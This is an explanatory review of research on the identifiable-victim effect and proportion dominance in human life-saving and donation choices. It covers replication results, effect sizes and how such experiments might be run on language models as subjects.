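# Identifiable-victim and proportion-dominance effects in language models' life-saving choices

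## The two effects and how to tell them apart

The identifiable-victim effect and proportion dominance are two patterns in how people decide whom to save. Either can lead people to save fewer lives than they could. Psychologists and economists have studied both for decades, and researchers have begun to ask whether language models (programs trained to predict and produce text) show the same patterns.

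Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested the identifiable-victim effect in 2007 with people who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey and could give any part of it to a charity that fights hunger. Some read a letter from the charity about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, while others read a version with figures for food shortages that affect millions. People who read about Rokia gave more, though a large replication in 2023 found no such difference. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) put much the same appeal to sixteen language models.

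In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) asked students to imagine an anthrax attack on two cities, with a limited stock of antibiotic that could go to only one of them. The drug would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in the first city, or 230 of the 920 at risk in the second. Choosing the second city saves five more people, but across ten scenarios of this kind, 48% of the answers leaned towards the option that saved a larger share of those at risk.

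The identifiable-victim effect means giving more help to a specific, described person than to anonymous people in the same need. The anonymous people are called statistical victims, meaning people in danger whom others know only as a number or a rate. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the contrast in 1968, and *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) illustrates it with Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas. The public sent her family over $700,000. The same money might have saved hundreds of anonymous children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

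Proportion dominance means judging a rescue more by the share of the endangered group it saves than by the number of lives it saves. The endangered group, called the reference group, is 300 people in one city and 920 in the other. Whoever writes the question often has some freedom in choosing the reference group, and so largely decides the share. For example, two road deaths a year can be half the toll at one junction or a small fraction of the toll in the surrounding region.

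Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, lists "reference group effect", "psychophysical numbing" and "drop-in-the-bucket thinking" (a phrase from Bartels and Burnett, 2011) as labels for the same sensitivity. Bartels applies "proportion dominance" to any sensitivity to the share saved, even in someone who cares more about the number saved.

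Responses also depend on whether each person judges one option alone (separate evaluation) or sees the options side by side (joint evaluation). Bartels explains the difference with an ice cream experiment by Hsee and Leclerc. People who saw only one cup offered more for seven ounces in an overfilled cup than for eight ounces in an underfilled one, but those who saw both offered more for the eight ounces. Few people know what eight ounces of ice cream should cost, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. The share of people saved is similarly easy to judge. A reader who sees only "230 of 920" cannot easily tell whether 230 is a lot, but can see at once that most of the people will die. When both cities are shown, anyone can compare 225 with 230, and Bartels finds a preference for the smaller rescue harder to defend.

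### The benchmark

Researchers measure both effects against a rule that counts every life saved equally, regardless of whose it is or how many other people were in danger. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) describes valuing every life equally as the egalitarian, normative model. Bartels adopts the psychologist Jonathan Baron's argument that a life should not lose value because the group around it is large. For now, the rule serves as a baseline, and whether it is the right rule is a separate question.

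Counting lives does not settle every choice. Mata's participants imagined two houses on fire, a small one with 10 people inside and a big one with 100. Some chose between saving all 10 in the small house and saving 10 in the big one. Both options save 10 people, so choosing the small house loses no lives. Others chose between saving the same 10 and saving 11 of the 100. Only this version made participants choose between saving a larger share of a group and saving more people.

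Mata also contrasts proportion dominance with denominator neglect, the opposite error, in which people go by the number when they should go by the share. For example, when offered a prize for drawing a winning ball, many people prefer a tray with 9 winners in 100 to one with 1 in 10, although their odds are worse. In a rescue, going by the share is an error under the counting rule, because that rule ranks options by the number of people saved.

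### Number, share and name in one formula

A small formula helps to keep these things apart. It is this report's own illustration and comes from no study. Let *s* be the number of people a rescue saves and *N* the number at risk. The value that a chooser puts on the rescue is

$$V = g \times s^{a} \times \left(\frac{s}{N}\right)^{b}$$

where *a* sets how strongly value grows with the number saved, *b* sets how strongly it grows with the share saved, and *g* is an extra factor for a named victim (with nobody named, *g* drops out). Counting lives is the case *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *g* = 1, in which a rescue is worth exactly the number of people it saves.

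Now compare saving 90 of 100 people with saving 120 of 1,200, nobody named. Counting lives favours the second rescue by 30 lives. The shares, 90% and 10%, point the other way. Dividing the value of the smaller rescue by the value of the larger gives

$$\left(\frac{90}{120}\right)^{a} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{b} = 0.75^{a} \times 9^{b}$$

and the chooser prefers the smaller rescue whenever this comes to more than 1. With *a* = 1, that happens once *b* exceeds ln(120/90) divided by ln 9, or about 0.13. This is a low bar. Someone with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 gives the number five times the weight of the share and still lets thirty more people die.

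The threshold for *b* is even lower in the published questions. In the anthrax scenario, the numbers are nearly equal but the shares differ threefold, so any *b* above 0.02 favours the first city. For 10 of 10 against 11 of 100, the threshold is about 0.04. People who choose the larger share in these cases may be using it as little more than a tie-breaker between numbers that look about the same. Preferring 90 of 100 to 500 of 5,000 would require a *b* of about 0.78, so it would be much stronger evidence that the share dominates.

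A single choice of this kind also can't distinguish a strong preference for high shares from a weak response to numbers, because the result depends on the size of *b* relative to *a* (in the worked example, *b* must exceed 0.13 times *a*). Someone who barely responds to numbers will therefore pick the 90 with only a slight preference for high shares. Separating the two requires comparisons that change one thing at a time. Comparing 90 saved of 100 with 900 saved of 1,000 holds the share fixed and isolates *a*. Comparing 90 of 100 with 90 of 1,200 holds the number saved fixed and isolates *b*. Comparing a named person with an unnamed one, each the only person in danger, isolates *g*.

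Four neighbouring terms also find a place in the formula.

| Term | Meaning | In the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Scope insensitivity | People value a benefit almost the same whatever its size | *a* close to 0 |
| Compassion fade | Feeling or giving falls as the number of victims rises | *a* below 0, if the help reaches all of them |
| Psychophysical numbing | The value of saving a fixed number of lives falls as the number at risk grows | *b* above 0, with *s* fixed |
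| Singularity effect | Identification raises giving for a single victim but not, or less, for a group | *g* above 1 for one victim, closer to 1 for a group |

Scope insensitivity and compassion fade can both occur without a reference group. For scope insensitivity, Västfjäll and colleagues cite an experiment in which donors who saw photographs gave about as much for one panda as for four. To test compassion fade, they asked Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to one named child, or to two named children together. The averages were 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. In both conditions the gift goes to every child in the appeal, so the proportion helped is the same and proportion dominance cannot explain the drop. Under the formula, the drop could mean either that value falls as the number rises (*a* below 0) or that the special pull of a single identified child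 (*g*) weakens when a second child appears. Telling these apart would take a matching pair of conditions with unidentified children.

### Why a named victim is also a whole group

The two main effects are easy to confuse because a single named victim is also a group of one. A donor who saves Rokia saves 100% of the people the letter describes, whereas an anonymous child is one among thousands or millions. Small and Loewenstein describe identified victims as becoming, in effect, their own reference group.

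In the formula, one named victim is worth *g* × *N*ᵇ times as much as one anonymous victim out of *N*. If *N* is 1,000 and *b* is 0.13, *N*ᵇ is about 2.5. With these numbers, a chooser would value the named victim about two and a half times as highly even if *g* were 1, meaning that the name had no effect. The chooser's donations alone would look just like an identifiable-victim effect.

Naming a victim changes other things too. In 1997, Jenni and Loewenstein proposed four possible causes of the effect. Identified victims are more vivid; they are certain to suffer without help, while statistical victims are only likely to; donors judge their case after the misfortune has happened; and their reference group is tiny. Their tests strongly supported only the reference-group explanation. A description such as "Rokia, seven, from Mali" also conveys a sex, an age and a country, so donors may be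 responding to little girls in poor countries rather than to identification itself.

Small and Loewenstein avoided the problem of information. They gave students $10 each in tokens, then had half of each group lose the tokens on the draw of a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one of the losers, identified only by a number. Some givers drew that number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Givers learned nothing else about the recipient, yet the average gift was $3.42 when they drew the number first and $2.12 when they drew it afterwards. The share explanation could still account for this gap, because each session of ten had five losers, so drawing a number arguably turns "one of five" into "one of one". If gifts are proportional to value, that shift would need a *b* of about 0.3 to produce the whole gap.

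To compare gaps like this across studies, researchers use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In the token experiment, the difference is $1.30 and the standard deviation, pooled over both conditions, is about $2.19, so *d* is about 0.59. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because *d* has no units, researchers can use it to compare a study in dollars with one in kronor. But *d* can mislead when applied to language models, because their answers to a repeated question may hardly vary. If the answers within each condition are nearly identical, a gap of ten cents produces an enormous *d*. If a model always gives the maximum in both conditions, the standard deviation is zero and *d* is undefined. This is a ceiling effect, in which the scale is too short to show any difference between the conditions.

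### Language models as subjects

To use a model as an experimental subject, researchers send it the same prompt many times and record the replies. Replies can differ because the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then samples one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a fragment other than the most likely one. Raiyan wrote each core scenario in three wordings, then ran each condition three times at temperature 0, where replies hardly vary, and ten times at temperature 0.7. These repeats measure how consistent one model is and are not equivalent to testing thirteen different people. Raiyan therefore treats them as replicates and gives every model equal weight in the pooled results. For a claim about models in general, the 51,955 trials are closer to a sample of sixteen models.

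Models also allow comparisons that are not really possible in research on people. Experimenters can compare a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with an instruction-tuned version of the same model, which has been trained further to follow instructions and please raters. This comparison only hints at what the further training changes. Raiyan points out that the two versions can differ in other ways, and one of the base models often failed to answer in the required format. Experimenters can also ask a model for a chain of thought, which is reasoning it writes out before it answers, and specify what that reasoning should focus on.

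The rest of the prompt needs as much care as the question itself. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments on language-model agents, found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and that a one-sentence persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect. In nine of Raiyan's ten experiments, the prompt cast the model as a participant in a behavioural economics study and told it to answer as a person would. If the model then gives $4, we can't tell from the amount whether it reflects the model's own pattern of choice or its imitation of a typical human donor.

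## Human experiments on named and statistical victims

In 1968 Thomas Schelling published the essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* in a book on public spending. Small and Loewenstein quote his line that a particular person's death brings "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion". He thought most of this disappears when the death is statistical, which implies that people respond differently because an individual victim moves them more. Experiments were slow to support this explanation, and Jenni and Loewenstein's 1997 tests found only weak support for an effect of vividness. Small and Loewenstein doubted that the share of the reference group fully explained the difference, and in 2003 they tested for an effect of identification after removing as many other differences as possible.

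### A victim chosen but not described

Donors can learn something about a victim from even a first name, so Small and Loewenstein varied only whether the victim had already been picked. In their token experiment, givers who drew a loser's number before deciding how much to give gave $1.30 more on average than those who drew it afterwards. Of those who drew before deciding, 46% gave at least half their money, compared with 19% of those who drew later. Similar shares gave nothing (15% and 19%).

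This is probably the cleanest manipulation anyone has used, because the money was real and nobody could be responding to a victim's age, sex or sad face. Small and Loewenstein also checked whether people who drew higher numbers gave more, and found no correlation. But the share explanation could still apply, and they assigned whole sessions to one condition or the other, so anything unusual about a session affected everyone in it.

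They then tested the idea in public places around Pittsburgh, including the airport. The 234 participants earned $5 for an unrelated survey and read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen the neediest family, and in the other it was going to choose. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The effect (*d* of about 0.26) is less than half the size of the laboratory effect and only just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.05).

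The source of the extra money also differed between the two experiments. At Habitat, 69.5% of people gave something when the family was already chosen, against 56.9% when it wasn't. Dividing the average donations by these fractions shows that people who gave donated about the same amount in both versions ($4.22 and $4.09). In the token game, the number of givers was nearly equal in both versions, but the size of their gifts was very different. A single mechanism could produce both patterns, but the data don't identify one. Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to another 42 students, who trusted the charity equally and thought the family equally needy in both versions. They also reported about the same sympathy and sense of responsibility. This gave no direct support to Schelling's explanation, but it was a weak test, with 21 students per letter and no money at stake.

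### Rokia and the effect of thinking

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, used much more realistic appeals, but with less control over how they differed. Their two letters for the charity Save the Children differed in almost everything. Rokia's letter had her photograph, said she was desperately poor and at risk of starvation, and promised that any money would go to her. The statistical letter listed food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi, a 42% fall in Zambia's maize production, four million displaced Angolans and 11 million Ethiopians in need of food. A donor might prefer Rokia because they can see her face, because one child is a smaller problem, or because it is clear where the money goes, and the donations alone don't show which reason applies. The paper is mainly about what happens when donors stop to think.

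In the first of its four experiments, 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus read one of the two letters. Half of them first read a short lesson about the identifiable-victim effect, with Jessica McClure as the example. Without the lesson, gifts averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims (*d* > 0.8). With the lesson, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson nearly closed the gap, almost entirely because gifts to Rokia fell by about half.

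The lesson told participants that people react "more strongly" to specific victims, which they might have taken as a hint that they give such victims too much. So a second experiment with 99 people compared that wording with one saying that people react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts fell between $1.00 and $1.43 in all four groups, with no significant differences. However, everyone got some version of the lesson, and with about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of wording.

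The third experiment omitted the lesson. Its 159 participants read Rokia's story, the statistics, or both. The average donation was $2.38 with the story alone, $1.14 with the statistics alone, and $1.43 with both. Donations in the combined version still went to Rokia, so adding facts about other hungry people reduced the average gift to her by 95 cents. The share explanation could account for this, since the statistics make one child seem like a tiny fraction of those in need.

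The fourth experiment was meant to get around that. Before reading a letter, 165 people answered either arithmetic questions (how far does an object moving at five feet per minute travel in 360 seconds?) or questions about feelings (what one word describes your feeling when you hear "baby"?). Neither set mentions hunger or large populations. Rokia received $2.34 after the feeling questions and $1.19 after the arithmetic, while the statistical victims received about $1.50 after either. Every group answered one of the two sets, so the arithmetic may have lowered gifts to Rokia or the feeling questions may have raised them. The first seems more likely, because Rokia received close to $2.34 in the third experiment, which had no such questions. The paper prints the same test statistic, 3.49, for a borderline result (*p* = 0.063) and for the drop in Rokia's gifts (*p* < 0.01), so at least one of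 these must be an error.

Small and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to sympathy coming before deliberation. Donors feel sympathy for Rokia quickly and without effort, and deliberation can then reduce it. Statistics produce little sympathy to begin with, so deliberation has little to reduce, and calculating doesn't create any. They write that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness". They do not think this holds everywhere, and cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which self-described liberals gave less help to AIDS patients whom they blamed for their infection, but only when a distracting task kept them from thinking it over.

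Direct evidence that feelings explain these results is limited. In the first experiment, participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between groups. The ratings correlated more strongly with donations among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). But with about thirty people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

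### One child or eight

Unlike the millions, Rokia is identified and is only one person. Kogut and Ritov (2005) separated these two factors in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*. Students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read about either one sick child or eight sick children who needed an expensive treatment to survive. Some also saw names, ages and a photograph. All the students then said how much they would give.

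*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) lists the average amounts given in this study, in the original currency. Participants gave 53 for a single child who was identified and 36 for one who was not, compared with 30 for a group of eight who were identified and 45 for a group who were not. Identification therefore seemed to increase giving to a single child and, if anything, reduce it for a group, although the difference for the group was not significant. This pattern is called the singularity effect. The students also reported the most distress over the single identified child.

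These four numbers help explain compassion fade. Västfjäll and colleagues found that giving dropped when a second named child appeared, which could be because there were more children or because identifying victims raises giving less when there is more than one. Kogut and Ritov also tested unidentified children, which helps separate the two explanations. Giving fell from one victim to eight only when the children were identified. Without names and photographs, the eight received somewhat more than the one. This points to the second explanation, at least for this sample of 112 students. The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?*, which pools results from 95 samples and 13,259 people, also finds a negative effect of group size, so the evidence for compassion fade does not rest on one or two experiments.

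The preference for a single victim also depends on whether people see the options together. In a companion paper with real money, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), Kogut and Ritov again found that donors gave more to one identified child than to an identified group when each donor saw only one of them. When donors had to choose between the child and the group, the preference reversed. According to Small and colleagues, donors who could give to either or both gave similar amounts to each, and less overall than donors who saw a single appeal. So the same people might look biased towards the individual or sensibly responsive to numbers, depending on how the experimenter presents the options.

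### How well the effect has held up

All these experiments used small groups. With thirty people in each of two conditions, a difference has to reach about half a standard deviation to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is small, only overestimates will be significant, and journals have tended to publish significant results, so the published effects may be too large. The pooled evidence fits this concern fairly well. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10. The effect was reliable mainly with a single victim, or in appeals with features such as a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need. The largest study included, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004.

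Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalyzed these studies in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and corrected for publication bias. Majumder and colleagues report that the correction reduced the average correlation to 0.002. The data were about fifteen times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one.

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* points out that the kind of analysis behind the 0.002 figure averages over several models, some of which assume that the effect is exactly zero. The more weight those models get, the closer the average is to zero, whatever the other models estimate. Roughly, if an effect and no effect start out equally likely, odds of fifteen to one for no effect give the zero models about 94% of the weight. For the overall average to be 0.002, the other models must put the correlation at about 0.03 on average,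 or a *d* of 0.06. This criticism is right about what 0.002 means, but a correlation of 0.03 is still very small.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no difference between identified and statistical victims. FORRT's replication atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists this as a failed replication of *Sympathy and callousness*. Victim type explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%, or a *d* of about 0.11. This result is hard to reconcile with the large gap found in 2007, but it does not rule out the *d* of 0.10 that Lee and Feeley reported.

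Majumder and colleagues preregistered a replication of Kogut and Ritov's study, recruited 2,003 Americans online in 2019, and kept 1,835 of them for analysis. Participants read about one sick child or eight, and about a drug that would save them if someone raised $500,000. They imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how many whole dollars they would give. On average, they offered the single child $2.75 when the child was identified and $2.85 when not (*d* = −0.05, 95% CI −0.23 to 0.13). They offered the group of eight $2.72 when the children were identified and $2.70 when not. There was also no singularity effect, and no difference in distress or sympathy.

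Majumder and colleagues give a *d* of 0.62 for the single child in the original study, but the averages and standard deviations printed beside it yield only about 0.26. The original analysis may have transformed the amounts, which would explain the mismatch. The replication did not find the effect, and its interval excludes both figures but includes an effect of 0.10.

Majumder and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their scale, which stopped at $5, whereas the original students could name any sum. About 36% of participants in one condition gave the maximum, so a ceiling effect might have hidden some differences, but it didn't hide all of them. In the same experiment, participants who learned the children's nationality gave less to Russian children than to American ones (*d* = 0.24). The Russian children also received less than children who weren't identified at all, presumably because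 of what American donors inferred from their names and nationality. Small and Loewenstein had avoided this confound by drawing numbers from a bag.

Participants in the replication were still willing to give practically the same amount whether their money would help to save one life or eight. Majumder and colleagues suggest that this is peculiar in its own right, and it is a clear case of scope insensitivity.

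Other recent studies have had mixed results. Majumder and colleagues list three experiments by Moche and Västfjäll (2021), with 1,508 participants from several countries, that found no overall effect of identification. In a 2023 study by Moche and colleagues, three adults attracted more help than one. Västfjäll helped establish compassion fade, so these findings don't come only from outside sceptics. However, the list is a selection of results that don't fit the effect, so it provides little evidence of how often the effect appears.

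### Which people to compare a model with

A researcher who finds a gap between a language model's treatment of named and statistical victims needs a human figure to compare it with. Cohen's *d* is a poor measure for this comparison if the model's answers barely vary. The gap as a percentage of the money available is easier to compare, and its values for the experiments above are as follows.

| Experiment | Comparison | Average gifts | Gap, as % of money available |
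|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, tokens | Recipient already drawn or not yet drawn | $3.42 and $2.12 of $10 | 13 |
| Small and Loewenstein, Habitat | Family already chosen or not yet chosen | $2.93 and $2.33 of $5 | 12 |
| Small and colleagues, first experiment, no lesson | Rokia or statistics | $2.83 and $1.17 of $5 | 33 |
| Small and colleagues, third experiment | Rokia or statistics | $2.38 and $1.14 of $5 | 25 |
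| Majumder and colleagues | One child, identified or not | $2.75 and $2.85 of $5 (imagined) | −2 |

Gifts out of $5 typically have a standard deviation of about $2, so Lee and Feeley's *d* of 0.10 equals about 20 cents, or 4% of the money. If a model gives Rokia more than it gives the statistical victims, and the difference is 25% of its budget, it closely matches the campus donors of 2007, but its gap is about six times the best estimate for people in general. If it shows no gap, it matches the large replications. That wouldn't mean the model had overcome a human bias, since it isn't clear that most people have the bias.

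A model that chooses between one named child and a group should also be compared with people who made the same choice. Kogut and Ritov's donors favoured the group when they had to choose. Results from charity appeals also may not carry over to direct decisions about who lives. *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* used resource-allocation choices and trolley dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The study found that identification sometimes had a negative effect. Culture also makes a difference. In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) asked Bedouin and Western Israeli participants about one child or eight, and those with more collectivist values were more likely to give similar amounts to both.

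No real money is at stake when a model chooses to donate, so people making hypothetical donations are a closer match than people making real ones, although Kogut and Ritov got similar results with both. The safest comparison would be with a new group of people who answer exactly the same prompt. Detecting a *d* of 0.10 with 80% power would take about 1,570 people in each condition, roughly fifty times as many as read Rokia's letter without the lesson in the first 2007 experiment.

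## Human experiments on the share of a group saved

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) offered the share explanation for the named-victim results in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*. They tested their four proposed causes (vividness, certainty, timing and a small reference group) with pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one of them.

### Testing four causes

In the first study, 86 people rated how important it was to remove each risk. They saw both versions of a scenario, separated by other questions. Another 41 people saw the two versions together and said which mattered more, or that they mattered equally.

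To test vividness, researchers described the victim of a road accident either as "a person" or as a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Most people rated both the same, while 13 rated the anonymous victim higher and 8 the secretary. To test timing, the researchers described someone who had already come into contact with a toxic pesticide or was about to. Prevention got the higher rating from 24 people and treatment from 12, the reverse of what a timing explanation predicts. To test certainty, they described either ten contaminated yogurts that would kill whoever ate them or an allergy expected to kill about ten of 1,000 buyers. The certain deaths were rated more important by 26 people and the uncertain ones by 6, but the difference mostly disappeared when people saw both versions together (11 against 8).

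Jenni and Loewenstein tested the effect of the share of a group saved with a road-safety programme that would save 25 lives a year, either out of the 50,000 people who die on American roads or out of the 25 who die at one highway interchange. Forty-four people rated the interchange programme higher, and 13 rated the national programme higher. People who saw both programmes together favoured the interchange by 21 to 3. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that people consciously accept the share saved as a reason for their choice.

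Ending all the deaths at one interchange may also sound cheaper or more believable than preventing 25 deaths somewhere in the country. So a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, described the same barriers and footbridge at the same intersection in every version, where two pedestrians died each year. Only the comparison figure changed. The two deaths were 2 of 4 at that intersection, 2 of 112 in southwestern Pennsylvania, or 2 of 1,700 in the whole state. People rated the project's priority from one to ten. Relative to each person's average rating across the survey, the scores were 0.66, 0.19 and −0.25. The difference fell just short of significance (*p* < 0.06), although the test did not account for the averages being in the predicted order. The other three causes made no significant difference, even though the vividness test now used a full news story about a man or woman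 trapped by an earthquake, sometimes with a photograph.

The data are too thin to support Jenni and Loewenstein's suggestion that the identifiable-victim effect may be "wholly attributable" to the reference group. Each version of the intersection question was read by 35 to 40 people, and the tests of the other causes used groups of about that size, which could easily have been too small to reveal moderate effects. Small and Loewenstein also later found an effect of identification while holding the group of possible recipients at five.

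### The same lives in a larger crisis

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested the effect of the share saved without identifying any victims. They asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country and to compare government programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera and save 4,500 lives each, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each refugee programme with a jobs programme and a transport programme, but never compared the two refugee programmes directly. They used a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers meant a preference for the refugee programme. The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. The gap is small, but on average the students preferred saving 4,500 lives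 to the jobs and transport programmes only when the camp was small.

When finally asked whether it was better to save lives in the smaller or the larger camp, 44% of the students chose the smaller, 14% chose the larger and 42% had no preference. The risk that scarce water might start a riot in a huge camp, or that the disease might return, could be a good reason to prefer the smaller one, but only one student mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, several of them as a reason to favour the larger camp.

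In the second study, 162 students decided whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. In a small camp, the plane would raise the share of the need for clean water that was met from 5% to 50%, or from 50% to 95%. In a large camp, it would raise that share from 5% to 7%, or from 93% to 95%. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in the small camps. The other students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 in small camps and 4.54 in large ones. They would have sent the plane 93% of the time to small camps and 59% of the time to large ones.

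The plane's equipment was either certain to work or had a 60% chance of working. The less reliable plane would save 40% fewer people on average, but the rated benefit fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size did not affect the number saved, yet it changed the ratings more than five times as much as reliability did. The design may have encouraged this, because the scenarios gave percentages and the figure of 1,500 appeared in the introduction.

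In the third study, another 165 students imagined chairing a charitable foundation and said how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. Each student answered for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. At those thresholds, the foundation would pay about $1,100 per life saved for the least deadly disease and $100 for the deadliest. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, with a median of 100 lives, or $100,000 per life.

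Taken literally, the medians of the larger group imply a very strong preference for high shares, with *b* more than four times as large as *a* in the formula. But the same students then ranked three proposals, which would save 10,000 of the 15,000, 15,000 of the 160,000, or 20,000 of the 290,000. Anyone who gave the share that much weight would rank them in that order, and only 16% did. About 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved. The students probably had no idea how many lives $10 million ought to save, and the death toll was the only figure they could start from. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues similarly suggest that many students picked a reasonable share for the disease with the lowest death toll and adjusted it downwards for the others.

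### When people see both options

The ranking task showed the proposals side by side and stated how many lives each would save, so either change could have reduced the effect. Other experiments with joint evaluation suggest that the effect also depends on what people give up by choosing the larger share.

| Experiment | Lives given up for the larger share | Who favoured the larger share |
|---|---|---|
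| Jenni and Loewenstein, 25 of 25 or 25 of 50,000 | None | 51% of people |
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 4,500 in a small or a large camp | None | 44% of people |
| Bartels, ten scenarios | Mostly 2% to 5% (not all human) | 48% of answers |
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, ranking | Half, against the proposal that saves most | 25% put it first |

The comparison is rough because different people answered in different formats. About half favoured saving the larger share of a group when that meant saving as many lives or slightly fewer, but far fewer did when it meant saving half as many.

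The 48% is a limited guide to decisions about people, because only three of Bartels's ten scenarios concern human lives. The others are about animals, plants, jobs and land. In one of these, about nature preserves, the option that saves the larger share also saves more acres as the appendix prints it, so the two goals don't conflict. His second study is a better guide. In it, 70 students answered three scenarios about human lives and three about natural resources, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer saving more) to 1 (strongly prefer the larger share). The average for human lives was 0.37, so the students leaned slightly towards saving more people.

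Bartels then showed the students the numbers again and asked what should have mattered. Of the 70, 49 rated the number saved as more important than the share. Students who had favoured larger shares also tended to say that the number should have influenced them more than it did, or the share less. Jenni and Loewenstein's participants seemed to endorse the share, but in their traffic question nobody had to give up lives for a larger share. The same distinction mattered in Mata's study, where people who chose the larger share deliberated less and did worse on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection, but only when that choice meant saving fewer lives.

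Individual differences are fairly large. For his third study, Bartels selected 29 students who said they relied on analysis and 25 who said they relied on intuition. The analytical students averaged 0.34, still well above zero, and the intuitive students averaged 0.52. Bartels gives a *d* of 1.0 for this gap, but the averages and standard deviations he reports yield about 0.6.

When students in Bartels's first study saw one option at a time, 34 of 44 gave more support to programmes with a small reference group than to those with a large one (0.88 on average, against 0.76). Analytical students did so about as much as the others. The size of a student's difference in support in this separate evaluation was also unrelated to the same student's preference in joint evaluation (*r* = 0.015). With 44 students, the study could have missed a modest correlation, but there is no sign that the two formats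 measure the same trait.

### Why the share might matter

As in the ice cream experiment, one explanation is that a share is easier to judge than a bare number. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) describe affect as a feeling of goodness or badness that arises quickly and automatically. A percentage close to 100 can produce that feeling by itself, but readers have little to compare "150 lives" with. In an airport-safety study, Slovic and colleagues found more support for a measure that would save a percentage of 150 lives at risk than for one that would save 150 lives, even though the first could not save more lives and might save fewer. However, the second description didn't state how many people were at risk, so some participants may have pictured 150 out of the millions who fly and reacted to a tiny share.

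A rescue can feel futile when it saves only a tiny share of the people at risk. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggest that people might act to cut a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 but see a cut from 99,000 to 98,000 as "a drop in the bucket". Consistent with this, an experiment in Baron's *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (1997) found that people were less willing to pay for government medical insurance against a disease when more patients were incurable, even though the number who could be cured was the same. Futility could also explain why so many people still prefer to save the larger share when they see two options side by side that save equally many people. If they preferred it only because numbers are hard to judge, the side-by-side comparison should mostly remove the preference.

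Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues start from psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with physical stimuli. Perceived size often follows a power law, $\psi = k\phi^{\beta}$, where $\phi$ is the physical size and $\beta$ is usually below 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. They cite a study of how people perceive war death tolls, which found a $\beta$ of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large (they write three times, which doesn't match the exponent). On this account, the value of a rescue is the felt difference between the death tolls with and without it, so saving the same number of lives feels less valuable as the toll grows.

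The water-plane study allows a rough check of whether the share of the whole camp matters beyond the number still in danger. Its percentages imply about 75,000 sick refugees in the large camp and 3,300 in the small one. With 93% of the need already met, the large camp had around 5,300 people still without water, and the small camp, with 5% met, had around 3,200. If only the number still without water mattered, students should have rated the two planes about equally. The reported averages imply ratings of roughly 4.8 for the large camp's plane and 6.2 for the small camp's, assuming that the effects of camp size and earlier aid add up (the analysis found no interaction between them). So the share seems to matter too, unless the students never worked these numbers out.

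Baron attributes the effect to people confusing proportions with differences. In his second experiment, people said how much of an imagined government windfall they would pay to reduce various risks. Their answers were the same whether he described the reduction as a percentage or as a number of lives, although they knew that some of the risks were much more common than others. Someone who distinguished the two quantities would answer the two versions differently, because a 10% reduction saves 100 people from a disease that kills 1,000 but 10,000 people from one that kills 100,000.

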